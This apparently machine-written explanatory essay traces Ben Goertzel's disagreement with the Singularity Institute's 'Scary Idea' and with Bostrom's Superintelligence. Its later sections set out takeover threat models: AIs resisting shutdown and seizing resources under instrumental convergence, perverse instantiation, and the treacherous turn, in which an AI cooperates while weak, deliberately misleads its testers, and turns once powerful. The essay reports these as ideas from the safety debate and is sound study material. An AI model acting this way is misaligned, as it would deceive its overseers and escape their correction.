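# Ben Goertzel's rejection of the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea" and its place in SingularityNET's thinking

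## What was Goertzel's role at the Singularity Institute?

Ben Goertzel trained as a mathematician and has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most domains at about human level or above. He leads SingularityNET, a project that aims to build AGI that no single party owns or controls. In October 2010 he published a blog post against what he named the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in California. This is the claim that advancing to AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race against its will. Goertzel returned to the dispute in 2015, replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in 2025, replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

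Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for two or three years at the end of the 2000s, but his role was closer to that of a grantee. The title can make him look more like a defector than he was. Yudkowsky is one of the Institute's founders, and it took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

Three more terms recur throughout the dispute. A superintelligence is an intelligence far beyond the human level in nearly every respect. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that happens too fast for humans to intervene. It would happen through self-improvement. A program as good at AI research as its makers could rewrite its own code, the new version would be better at rewriting code, and the gains could compound. Friendly AI is the Institute's term for AI designed to stay beneficial to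 humans even as it improves itself. Keeping it beneficial during self-improvement is the hard part, because the good behavior has to survive every rewrite, including those no human has read.

### The mailing lists and the visit to Webmind

Goertzel and Yudkowsky met through email. In the late 1990s people interested in transhumanism, the use of technology to pass beyond human biological limits, gathered on a mailing list named Extropy. Goertzel described the list to the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Most members, he recalled, expected upgraded humans to stay in charge of the future. He and Yudkowsky belonged to a minority of perhaps a tenth who thought human intelligence nowhere near the limit that physics allows. His argument for this is simple. Evolution made the cheetah fast, but nobody thinks the cheetah is the fastest runner that anyone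 could build, and he sees no reason why the human brain should be the exception. (He already believed then that AI should run on machines all over the world with no central owner.)

An offshoot list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), began in February 2000. It was for people who would not be shocked by any idea about the future, including the idea that humans might be to a superintelligence roughly what an amoeba is to humans. Goertzel told Shapira that he and Yudkowsky "saw eye to eye" on that.

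According to his CV (2021), Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989, held university posts in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, and was then chief technology officer from 1997 to 2001 at Webmind, a New York company where he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers and helped raise $21 million. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was about twenty when SL4 began and never attended college. An interviewer for Scientific American, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, called him a "stubbornly original theorist of intelligence".

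In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, which sold commercial software but was also openly trying to build AGI. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel Flare, a programming language he was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel has seen this as a contradiction in Yudkowsky's position ever since.

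By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in 2000 to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes its first mission statement, taken from the tax filings, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Goertzel told Shapira that Yudkowsky believed himself at the time to be the only person who knew how to build a beneficial superintelligence. Someone who believes that can consistently ask everyone else to stop trying to build one, though the belief may seem arrogant. MIRI says that between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realized that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem in its own right. The Institute turned most of its research to that problem, and it canceled Flare in 2003.

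Goertzel and Yudkowsky stayed on working terms. When Goertzel and Pennachin (2006) edited *Artificial General Intelligence*, which helped establish the term, Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on how to engineer minds and make them safe.

### OpenCog and the title

In 2007 the Institute changed its mission to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and fostering a research community around AGI. It still planned to build AGI, and Goertzel had experience with such work. After Webmind closed, he had started a new company, Novamente, with its own AGI design. The Timelines chronology, relying on a history page formerly on the Institute's site, lists him as becoming Director of Research in 2007.

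Goertzel's main work in that role was leading OpenCog, an open-source framework for AGI. David Hart, the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects, was joint manager. The Institute announced the project to supporters in its *February 2008 Update*. OpenCog would give researchers a shared in-memory store of knowledge, a scheduler, and slots where different teams could plug in their own reasoning or learning algorithms, so that these could work together on the same knowledge.

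OpenCog's wiki page *The Open Cognition Project* listed the Singularity Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors, with the Institute as a major source of funding and Novamente supplying mostly staff and other resources. From January 2008 the Institute paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt. Novamente also donated a large body of code and designs from the years 2001 to 2007. Google then funded eleven students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in biology over the summer. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), one of them worked with Pitt on moving Novamente's probabilistic reasoning system from proprietary code into the open project.

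Two developers were a sizeable commitment for an organization as small as the Institute. In *SIAI—An Examination*, a review of the Institute's tax filings, Reinhart (2011) found that three large donors gave it a total of $323,000 in 2007, and that 2008 was the only year since 2002 in which it ran a deficit. Reinhart attributed the deficit to spending the previous year's surplus but did not list OpenCog's cost separately, so it remains unclear how much of the money went to the project.

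Goertzel took the title of Director of Research when the Singularity Institute was helping to fund OpenCog. In his 2010 post *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the futurist think tank IEET also carried, he wrote that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". Other people directed the rest, and occasional talk of running things in a more unified way came to nothing, which he considered ordinary for a small start-up. A biography that the Lifeboat Foundation posted during his tenure instead described him as "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division".

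The Institute's output in those years fits the modest version much better. In early 2009 its researchers were working on a software tool to expose inconsistencies in people's forecasts and a survey of expert opinion about AI timelines and risks. The papers and talks that Reinhart reproduces from the Institute's 2009 list deal with arms control, machine ethics, forecasting and human bias. Goertzel appears once, for a conference talk about virtual pets and robot children. He was also chief executive of two companies at the time. His 2021 CV does not list the Institute among his jobs, and MIRI's current account of its history mentions neither him nor OpenCog.

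In the 2025 essay, Goertzel writes that he was "Head of Research" for a time in "the early aughts", but that date cannot be right. The Institute gave him the title in print in February 2008, he signed an email to OpenCog's student applicants with it in 2009, and the Institute still used it for his talk at its conference that October. He most likely misremembered, since he also dates the *Artificial General Intelligence* book to 2005 in the same essay, while the publisher gives November 2006. The error matters a little because a tenure in the early 2000s would place him beside Yudkowsky in the Flare years, or in the middle of the Institute's turn toward safety. He arrived after that turn, when the Institute's leading thinker already saw the safety of AGI as the central problem.

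### How the arrangement ended

Tyler Emerson, executive director since 2004, had brought the Institute its large donors and its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. OpenCog also dated from his tenure. He left early in 2009. His successor, Michael Vassar, came from a music-licensing firm and had long been interested in the risks of nanotechnology and AI. *Introducing Myself* (2009) lists Vassar's plans, which did not include OpenCog. He wanted to produce publications that would improve thinking about the potential and safety of advanced AI, give grants to promising outside scholars, add more research fellows, and continue the Institute's forecasting work.

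In his 2010 post, Goertzel dates the change to this handover. He writes that the relationship between the Institute and OpenCog "diminished substantially", that the Institute decided the project was no longer within its focus, and that "after a bit of delay" he gave up the title of Director of Research, which no longer described anything he did. He gives no exact date, but it must fall between October 2009, when the Institute still used that title for him, and October 2010, when he was writing as one of its advisers. The Institute changed its mission statement again in 2010, and its first aim became to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI.

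So the break, if it was one, was administrative before it was philosophical. In 2025 Goertzel gave more weight to ideas. He said that the post had given both sides a chance to reconcile their views, that they had largely failed, and that he left in "friendly, mutually respectful disagreement on many fundamentals". Both accounts may well be true, though the one from 2010 is much closer to the events. There was little ill will. In 2010 he praised the Summits, credited the Institute with getting OpenCog started, and said he enjoyed serving with Vassar on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist association. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as an adviser to the Institute in June 2011. OpenCog continued with other funding, including a Hong Kong grant that paid seven programmers to make video game characters run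 on it.

### Shared beliefs, different methods

Most AI researchers of the 2000s would have found Goertzel and the Institute hard to tell apart. Both thought that machines could far surpass human intelligence, and that this might happen within decades or sooner. If anything Goertzel was the bolder forecaster. At the 2009 Summit, as The New Atlantis (2009) reported, he reminded the audience of his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said that seven years were left, provided that people really tried. (They did not, he says now, and his current estimate for human-level AGI is about 2029.)

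Goertzel also accepted that powerful AI is dangerous. In the 2010 post he agrees with Bostrom that AGI is a potential existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. When Shapira asked him much later whether a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, he said yes, and added that an AI below the human level could too if someone connected it to the world's weapons. He also told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI.

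The two sides differed over how to learn enough to handle AGI. Goertzel's plan, in the 2010 post, begins with building early-stage systems such as artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, game characters and robot servants. Researchers would then study these systems' behavior, including their ethics and their thinking, and use the results to work toward a theory of both. Only then would humanity choose whether to go ahead to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. Goertzel's company, Novamente, did roughly this kind of early-stage work. It made software for virtual pets, and at the 2009 Summit he showed a dog in the online world Second Life as a step toward AGI, then asked the audience for money and C++ programmers.

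Yudkowsky started with theory. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes his aim as a "reflective decision theory", a mathematical account of how an agent should choose when one of its options is to rewrite itself. Such an agent could accidentally change its own goals while making itself more efficient, so the theory would have to show how it can alter its code repeatedly and keep its original goals. Virtual dogs offer no evidence on this, because they cannot rewrite themselves. By Goertzel's account, the Institute's research group was doing no practical AGI work in 2010.

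For a while the Institute had accommodated both methods. In its February 2008 newsletter, it reassured supporters that OpenCog's early software would fall "extremely short of AGI", so the deeper ethical problems would arise in practice only later. It also included the view of Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin that a broad community of developers can provide oversight that a small, insular team cannot, but warned of the "obvious risks" of open code as a system grows more intelligent.

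That truce depends on being able to tell, at each stage, how far a system still is from a takeoff. Goertzel thought this would be fairly easy, since he expected progress toward human-level intelligence to be gradual and a very capable system to be easy to recognize. But if an early system might improve itself beyond control before anyone noticed, running the experiment is itself dangerous, and the theory has to come first. By 2010 some of the Institute's sympathizers had reached that conclusion about OpenCog. They left many comments on Goertzel's blog hoping that his project would fail so that it would not kill everybody, and he wrote the post about the Scary Idea to answer them.

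## What is the Scary Idea, and why did Goertzel reject it?

Some comments on Goertzel's blog in October 2010 went well beyond hoping that OpenCog would fail. One reader wrote that anyone who went ahead with an AGI without being completely certain it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Others emailed Goertzel to ask for a full statement of his views on the Singularity Institute, which he posted on 29 October.

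Goertzel stated the Scary Idea as the claim that building AGI without a proof of safety is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The words "highly likely" matter because he already accepted that AGI could kill everyone. He included "involuntary" because he had no objection to people choosing to become something more than human. He hoped to do so himself, provided that anyone who preferred to stay human could. He found "provably" hard to define. A mathematical proof needs assumptions to apply to the real world, so he took the word to mean that safety follows from assumptions some responsible party finds reasonable, though nobody had told him who that party was.

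### The four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he had not found a clear argument for the Scary Idea. So he built one himself, out of things he had heard and read from people around the Institute:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little or no respect for them.
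3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Together, these premises imply that an advanced AGI without a proof of safety will probably take off, and that it will probably be like the great majority of minds, which have no use for people. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises. He didn't accept the premises, though he was much surer about some than others.

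He found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible". His one doubt was that a sufficiently intelligent mind might come to feel connected to the rest of the universe and so be reluctant to crush other sentient beings. He was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

He had already made a better objection in 2010, when Anna Salamon of the Institute gave a guest lecture to a class that he and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. Goertzel described the exchange to Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and when he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an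 AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then raise it with care and bring it into society. Salamon then said only that the risk was still above zero.

Goertzel was right about this. Most ways of assembling aircraft parts produce something that cannot fly, but that is little evidence about whether aircraft designed by engineers will fly. The comparison only helps him if AGI designers know what they want to build and how to build it, which contradicts the premise about fragile values.

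Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile. He thought they were fairly robust because they have changed throughout history, take many forms today, and would, he expected, go on changing alongside AGI. This is probably the weakest of his answers, partly because he worded the premise inaccurately. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a thread on LessWrong, a discussion site that many of the Institute's supporters used, a commenter pointed out that the main worry was programmers underestimating how complex human values are and putting a crude substitute into the machine, rather than values drifting. Values can last for thousands of years in people and still be very easy to copy wrongly into a machine. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up with a goal that it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley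 faces.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He was more confident that people would see one coming, because he thought it very unlikely before some system had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He complained that he had seen no careful argument for the hard takeoff premise. This is a little unfair, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, although a reader would have had to piece the argument together from the exchange.

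His agnosticism did not last long. By March 2011 he and Richard Loosemore had argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore 2011, the version on IEET's site) that runaway self-improvement, or an "intelligence explosion", was probable. Such an explosion could still be slow enough for humans to intervene. But once Goertzel thought it probable, his optimism had to rest mostly on what kind of AGI it would produce.

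Goertzel had said in 2010 that he had no strong sense of the probability on that question. He thought it would depend on many features of the AGI, which researchers would identify over years and decades by experimenting with early systems. If nobody knows the odds, the Institute was not justified in saying "highly likely", but Goertzel could not say "unlikely" either, and for the most part he didn't. He claimed that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

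### Why "possible" can be enough

That distinction is correct, but it does not settle what anyone should do. The following numbers are invented only to show how the reasoning works. A pessimist and a doubter each estimate the chance of a hard takeoff, then the chance that it would kill everyone, and multiply the two.

| | Chance of a hard takeoff | Chance it is fatal, if it happens | Chance of both |
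|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Doubter | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Only pessimists believe the Scary Idea. A doubter can truthfully say that the disaster it predicts is possible but unlikely. Yet no regulator would license a reactor with even a 1% chance of killing everyone. About 7 billion people were alive in 2010, so that chance means 70 million expected deaths, not counting people born later.

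Goertzel would reply that waiting kills people too. He wrote that advanced AGI could cure diseases and greatly extend life, so someone who holds it back over speculative worries is "killing my grandma". This is a serious point, and it can go into the same calculation. Around 55 million people die each year. If AGI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, completely removing the doubter's 1% risk would be worth a delay of about fifteen months. If AGI prevented only a tenth of those deaths, it would be worth a delay of nearly thirteen years, and far longer if future generations count. So the doubter has good reason to be very cautious, though how cautious depends on questions that "possible is not likely" leaves open.

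A commenter in the LessWrong thread raised a fair objection to careless versions of this argument. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, such as killer vacuum cleaners, and demand money because nobody can rule it out. So the doubter's 1% needs a reason behind it, and Goertzel's own concessions provide one. He thought a hard takeoff possible, found the premise about random minds plausible, and had no estimate of how a takeoff would end. Somebody with no idea about either probability might put both at one half, which multiplied together gives 25%.

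### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Goertzel also doubted the Institute's remedy, provably safe AGI. He gave several reasons to think it is infeasible, some much stronger than others.

He first argued that a proof is about a mathematical computer, while a real computer obeys physical laws that scientists sometimes revise. In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (March 2010), he had noted that someone in the 1800s could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the physics of the day. In October he added that no proof can rule out aliens who wait for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 and then come down to eat it.

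Yudkowsky had already answered this seven months earlier, in a comment on the March post. The proof he had in mind would cover only what happens inside the processor. It would show that the AI tries to maximize a certain goal given its beliefs, and that it keeps this property as it modifies itself. He told Goertzel that he was "arguing against a bit of a strawman". Goertzel rewrote the post to distinguish an "internally" Friendly AI from a "physically" Friendly one, and said he was worried about the connection between the two. This worry has some merit, since an AI with perfectly stable goals could still do great harm if its beliefs were wrong. But hungry aliens would be just as bad for people who had built an unproven AGI, so they are no reason to skip the proof.

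His point about defining safety is stronger. A proof that a certain kind of AGI will always pursue its goal is useful only if that goal captures what people mean by safety. Goertzel thought people grasp this mostly through empathy, habit and experience, and cannot write it down as a formula. He expected an AGI to learn human values best by living among humans, which offers no guarantees.

Yudkowsky proposed using what he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition as G. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder Steve. The AI looks into Fred's mind, finds that his stated reasons cover up hatred, and predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified. It concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

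In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel retold the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred has decided to marry Susie, but the AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother and rules that he doesn't really want to. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that overruled them like this. Fred might also grow into many different future Freds, and someone would have to choose how to average them. Goertzel had seen something similar when he used a reasoning program to repair an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very far from the original set, even though a consistent set lay close by.

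Goertzel's alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, starts from what people want and believe now. The AI searches for one set of goals and beliefs that is logically consistent, compact, supported by evidence, and as similar as possible on average to the sets people hold. He thought programmers could test a simple version with existing tools. He admitted that it would probably take on more of humanity's bad side than Yudkowsky's version would, that its results would depend on how the designers weighted the criteria, and that it guaranteed nothing. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he recast the idea in 2012 because readers mistook aggregating values for averaging them.

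An AGI given a good G would also have to keep it. In another post that March, Goertzel (2010) called a system "steadfast" if it goes on pursuing the same goals over a long period. He designed GOLEM, the goal-oriented learning meta-architecture, to be such a system. It can wrap around many kinds of AGI, and it includes a separate prediction program whose probability estimates help the system judge which changes to itself are likely to serve its original goals. Goertzel considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but said it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system that was practical to run would be somewhat unpredictable, and cited neuroscience and his own design work in support.

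He may well have been right, but this is an odd argument for an optimist. If any feasible AGI is unpredictable, nobody can prove that it will stay kind or be very confident that a good upbringing will keep it kind. The difficulty of a proof doesn't make an unproven design any safer. Ten years later, Goertzel (2020) was still working on the worry that repeated self-modification could cause radical "goal drift".

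### Experiment and its risks

Without a proof, Goertzel fell back on his plan to study early-stage AGIs first and decide about superintelligence afterward. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter supported the objection that these experiments might themselves set off a takeoff by arguing that programs almost never work correctly the first time they run.

Other commenters thought this proved too much. One warned that a less careful team would build the AGI while a careful team searched for its proof. Another doubted that a complete proof was feasible but still wanted researchers to work toward one, since at the time most of them published everything and took no safety precautions. A third suggested using AGIs of limited intelligence to help find the proof, without letting them improve themselves in the meantime. This is fairly close to Goertzel's plan, but it adds a rule he did not state, that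 nobody lets the system rewrite itself until the proof exists.

Goertzel accepted that his plan was risky, and he worried most about what people would do. "Nasty" people might use early AGIs for massive destruction, or they might hurry to build a superhuman AGI, which would then do bad things "of its own volition". He insisted that this was different from the Scary Idea, but it is not very different, because he granted that an AGI from a hasty builder could turn on humanity by itself. The remaining dispute is whether a careful builder can do better without a proof. He wrote that people must think hard about these dangers and protect against them "as necessary", but he did not explain how. He didn't think stopping was an option, because humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, and he suspected that unaided human minds could not cope with the other technologies on the way.

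### Did the Institute ever supply the argument?

Goertzel had asked readers to send him a link if a clear argument for the Scary Idea existed. The closest anyone came in the LessWrong thread was Yudkowsky's 44-page paper "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", followed by his blog post "What I Think, If Not Why". Three days after Goertzel's post, another LessWrong contributor, who could not find such a document either, posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010). The topics it requested included the likelihood of gradual development versus an intelligence explosion, the feasibility of provably safe AGI, and the possible downsides of slowing down AI research.

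Muehlhauser took up the complaint in early 2012, in a dialogue with Goertzel that ran for several months. Much of the first part is about a machine whose goal is to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel usually defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By that definition the machine could be very intelligent, but he still felt that its goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's standards. The machine would judge any change of goal by its existing goal, and giving up that goal would lead to fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

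Goertzel then gave a more concrete reason for doubting that such a machine could exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind probably runs largely on unconscious processes that interact with the world around it. Its goals would therefore drift, and he had a strong intuition that they would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal. He said that he had no rigorous argument for this, and that the Institute had none for its side. But a mind's goals could also drift away from kindness. Goertzel's theory is reassuring only if they drift toward something better, and he supported that with intuition alone.

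Goertzel's complaint that the argument was missing held up much better. He asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was a widely shared intuition with no rigorous argument behind it. Muehlhauser more or less admitted this. He agreed with Goertzel that the view was common at the Institute, and he said publicly that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he ended up believing after working through the question.

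Muehlhauser had already made a start with Salamon in the paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Its main claims are that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is then a good chance of vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel agreed with nearly all of this and called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". He pointed to the word "could", which is weaker than the "almost sure" Salamon had used in front of Goertzel's students. Muehlhauser conceded that the paper covered only the basics.

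In 2013 the Institute collected the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in a book, together with a technical report by Yudkowsky on how fast a takeoff might go. A reader of the 2012 dialogue condensed the case into a few steps: a hard takeoff makes the AI enormously powerful, its goals become fixed in the process, and unless those goals include everything that humans value, the result is horrible. In 2016 Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a short numbered list of premises and asked which of them he denied. In his reply, Caplan (2016) agreed with the first premise, at least to the extent that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky's list improves on the argument about random minds because it applies to minds that people design on purpose.

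Goertzel's complaint was right in 2010, and the Institute's later writings answer only part of it. They lay out the argument clearly enough for a critic to see the steps and say which one he rejects, but they don't show that the conclusion is "highly likely". To show that, the Institute would have needed good reasons to think that a careful builder without a proof would nearly always get the AI's goals wrong, and that nobody would be able to correct them afterward.

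In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel also acknowledged that his strong intuition was that OpenCog, if people raised it properly, would become a benevolent human-level intelligence, but that he could fully argue only that this seemed plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is probably an accurate description of modern democracies, but it is weaker as a justification, because most projects that people start on a hunch endanger only their founders and investors, and Goertzel had agreed that this one could, at worst, kill everyone.

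## How did Goertzel answer Bostrom's Superintelligence?

In his 2010 post, Goertzel listed Bostrom, Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the knowledgeable futurists who did not accept the Scary Idea. Four years later Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The book helped persuade Elon Musk to give $10 million for research on making AI beneficial, and the two largest shares went to Bostrom's institute and to MIRI. In his long review, *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Goertzel called the book a more rigorous and sober statement of the Scary Idea than anyone directly involved with the Institute had produced, but he did not find its arguments any stronger than theirs.

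Goertzel thought that all of the book's big ideas had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writings, so he answered both men together. He attributed six claims to them:

| Claim | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| Known physics very probably allows superintelligence. | Agrees |
| Machines that improve themselves are a very likely route to it. | Agrees |
| Humans will usually find it very hard to predict where such a machine will end up. | Agrees |
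| A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and can modify itself freely will probably end up with other goals. | Agrees |
| A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely have goals that fit poorly with human values. | Partly agrees |
| This will quite likely end the human race, because the machine will care about people as little as builders care about ants under a construction site. | Mostly disagrees |

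The claim about changing goals misrepresents Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued nearly the opposite, that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change because it is more likely to achieve them if it still holds them in the future. He allowed exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much memory. But his main fear was that a machine would keep a bad goal, while Yudkowsky also worried that it might lose a good one by accident. Goertzel, by contrast, expects goals to drift as a matter of course, so he needs some other reason to think that the result will be good for people.

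### Can a very intelligent machine have a stupid goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can "in principle" be combined with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be brilliant at all of these and want only to calculate the digits of pi. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent may not stay intelligent for long.

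Goertzel objected to the phrase "in principle" in Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals very smart minds are likely to have in practice. He also doubted that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and thought that some kinds of mind might suit some goals much better than others.

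Goertzel was right that the thesis doesn't answer this, but Bostrom did not offer it as a forecast. He used it to argue against assuming that a superintelligence must be benevolent because people associate benevolence with wisdom. That argument requires only that a superintelligence *could* have a stable and overwhelming goal of some other kind. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, also highlights the word "could" as significant. The chicken is a poor comparison, too, because physicists can show that its odds are minuscule, while nobody can calculate the odds of a superintelligence with a foolish goal.

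Bostrom did give one reason to think such goals likely. He wrote that a machine that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. A programmer can define pi in a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to define welfare that way. Goertzel answered that nobody will have to, because he thought real AGIs would form their goals through a mixture of initial programming and long interaction with people. His view has held up fairly well, since today's language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and their developers then shape them with examples and feedback, though it doesn't settle whether they learn the right goals.

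### Do most minds want the same means?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so they are "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". These means include staying in existence, keeping one's goals, getting smarter and acquiring resources. Even a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources, because it can always check the count again. Pursuing these means can make a machine with a harmless-sounding goal dangerous to people, who need some of the same resources and might try to switch it off.

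Goertzel fairly complained that Bostrom's "broad spectrum" could mean 90% of likely minds or 0.01%. He also thought Bostrom was projecting animal drives onto machines, much as a dog might suppose that all future super-dogs will care about sex, meat and running around in fields. Bostrom's 2012 paper already contained a good reply. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because not doing it gets in the way of other things they want. Similarly, a machine that wants to make paperclips needs only the ability to plan to see that it can't make them once it is switched off.

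Goertzel's other argument was about competition between AGIs. Suppose one AGI will build any successor it can think of, while a rival builds only successors that share its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably produce the stronger successor and win. If so, the most powerful minds would be the ones best at gaining power, not the ones that guard their goals. Goertzel asked why such minds should be hostile to traditional humans, but they could be dangerous without hostility if they wanted the land people live on. He also thought that simple competition between AGIs was not very likely, and without it the argument gives little support to either side.

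Goertzel has since become more dismissive. When Shapira suggested in their 2026 debate that powerful agents with different goals will come into conflict because they share one game board, Goertzel called this "a very childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe". He pointed out that he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this has little to do with what he has done with his life. But the children are safe with him because he cares about them, and the question he was answering was whether a superintelligence would care about people.

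### Raising a machine instead of programming it

Goertzel repeated his point from 2010 that AGIs will not be random minds. In late 2015 he developed it into a more specific claim, the Value Learning Thesis, in an article for IEET. The thesis concerns a system that people consistently teach human values in real situations as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level. If such a system has little computing power to spare, he argued, it will very probably come to hold those values, because holding them is easier than faking them. Keeping up many lies quickly gets complicated, and people who live for years in a foreign culture often end up sincerely adopting it. Goertzel thought the complexity of human values would make them hard for a machine to fake, whereas Yudkowsky had argued that this complexity meant a machine would probably miss them.

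This is his best argument for optimism about human-level systems, though he admitted that it may hold only for some designs. The argument has two gaps. A superintelligence would have computing power to spare, and a machine might learn something simpler than human values that happens to match them in every situation its teachers thought of, in which case it would neither hold those values nor be faking them.

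Bostrom called one version of this failure perverse instantiation, in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would hate. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. If it is told not to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Goertzel thought this was an objection only to simple designs, in which programmers write down a goal and the machine maximizes it. He thought a machine that absorbed values from living with people would understand what they meant by smiling.

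Richard Loosemore, whose work inspired the Value Learning Thesis, had gone further. He argued that an AI that interpreted "maximize human happiness" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring nearly everything it knew about what people meant. Such an AI, he said, would make similar mistakes elsewhere, such as writing a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and would fail its tests long before it became dangerous. But this argument depends on why the AI stacks the blocks. If it does so because obedience currently serves its real goal, it can understand every instruction, pass every test, and still choose the drip later. Bostrom described this kind of AI, which understands what people meant but has no motive to act on it. Goertzel granted that an AI without a written goal could learn the wrong lessons, or could behave well for a while and then stop.

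### Can experiments on weak systems reveal a treacherous turn?

Bostrom called this last possibility the treacherous turn. In Bostrom (2014), *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he tells a story in which driverless cars and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test an early general AI in a sealed environment, find that it cooperates better with every improvement, and let it out. It had cooperated because it was weak, and once it is strong enough it strikes "without warning or provocation".

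In one stranger version of the story, an AI deliberately malfunctions in an interesting way so that engineers draw a false lesson from the failure and trust its successor too much. In another, the AI has no plan to deceive anyone. It wants to make its sponsor happy and could be helpful for years, until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

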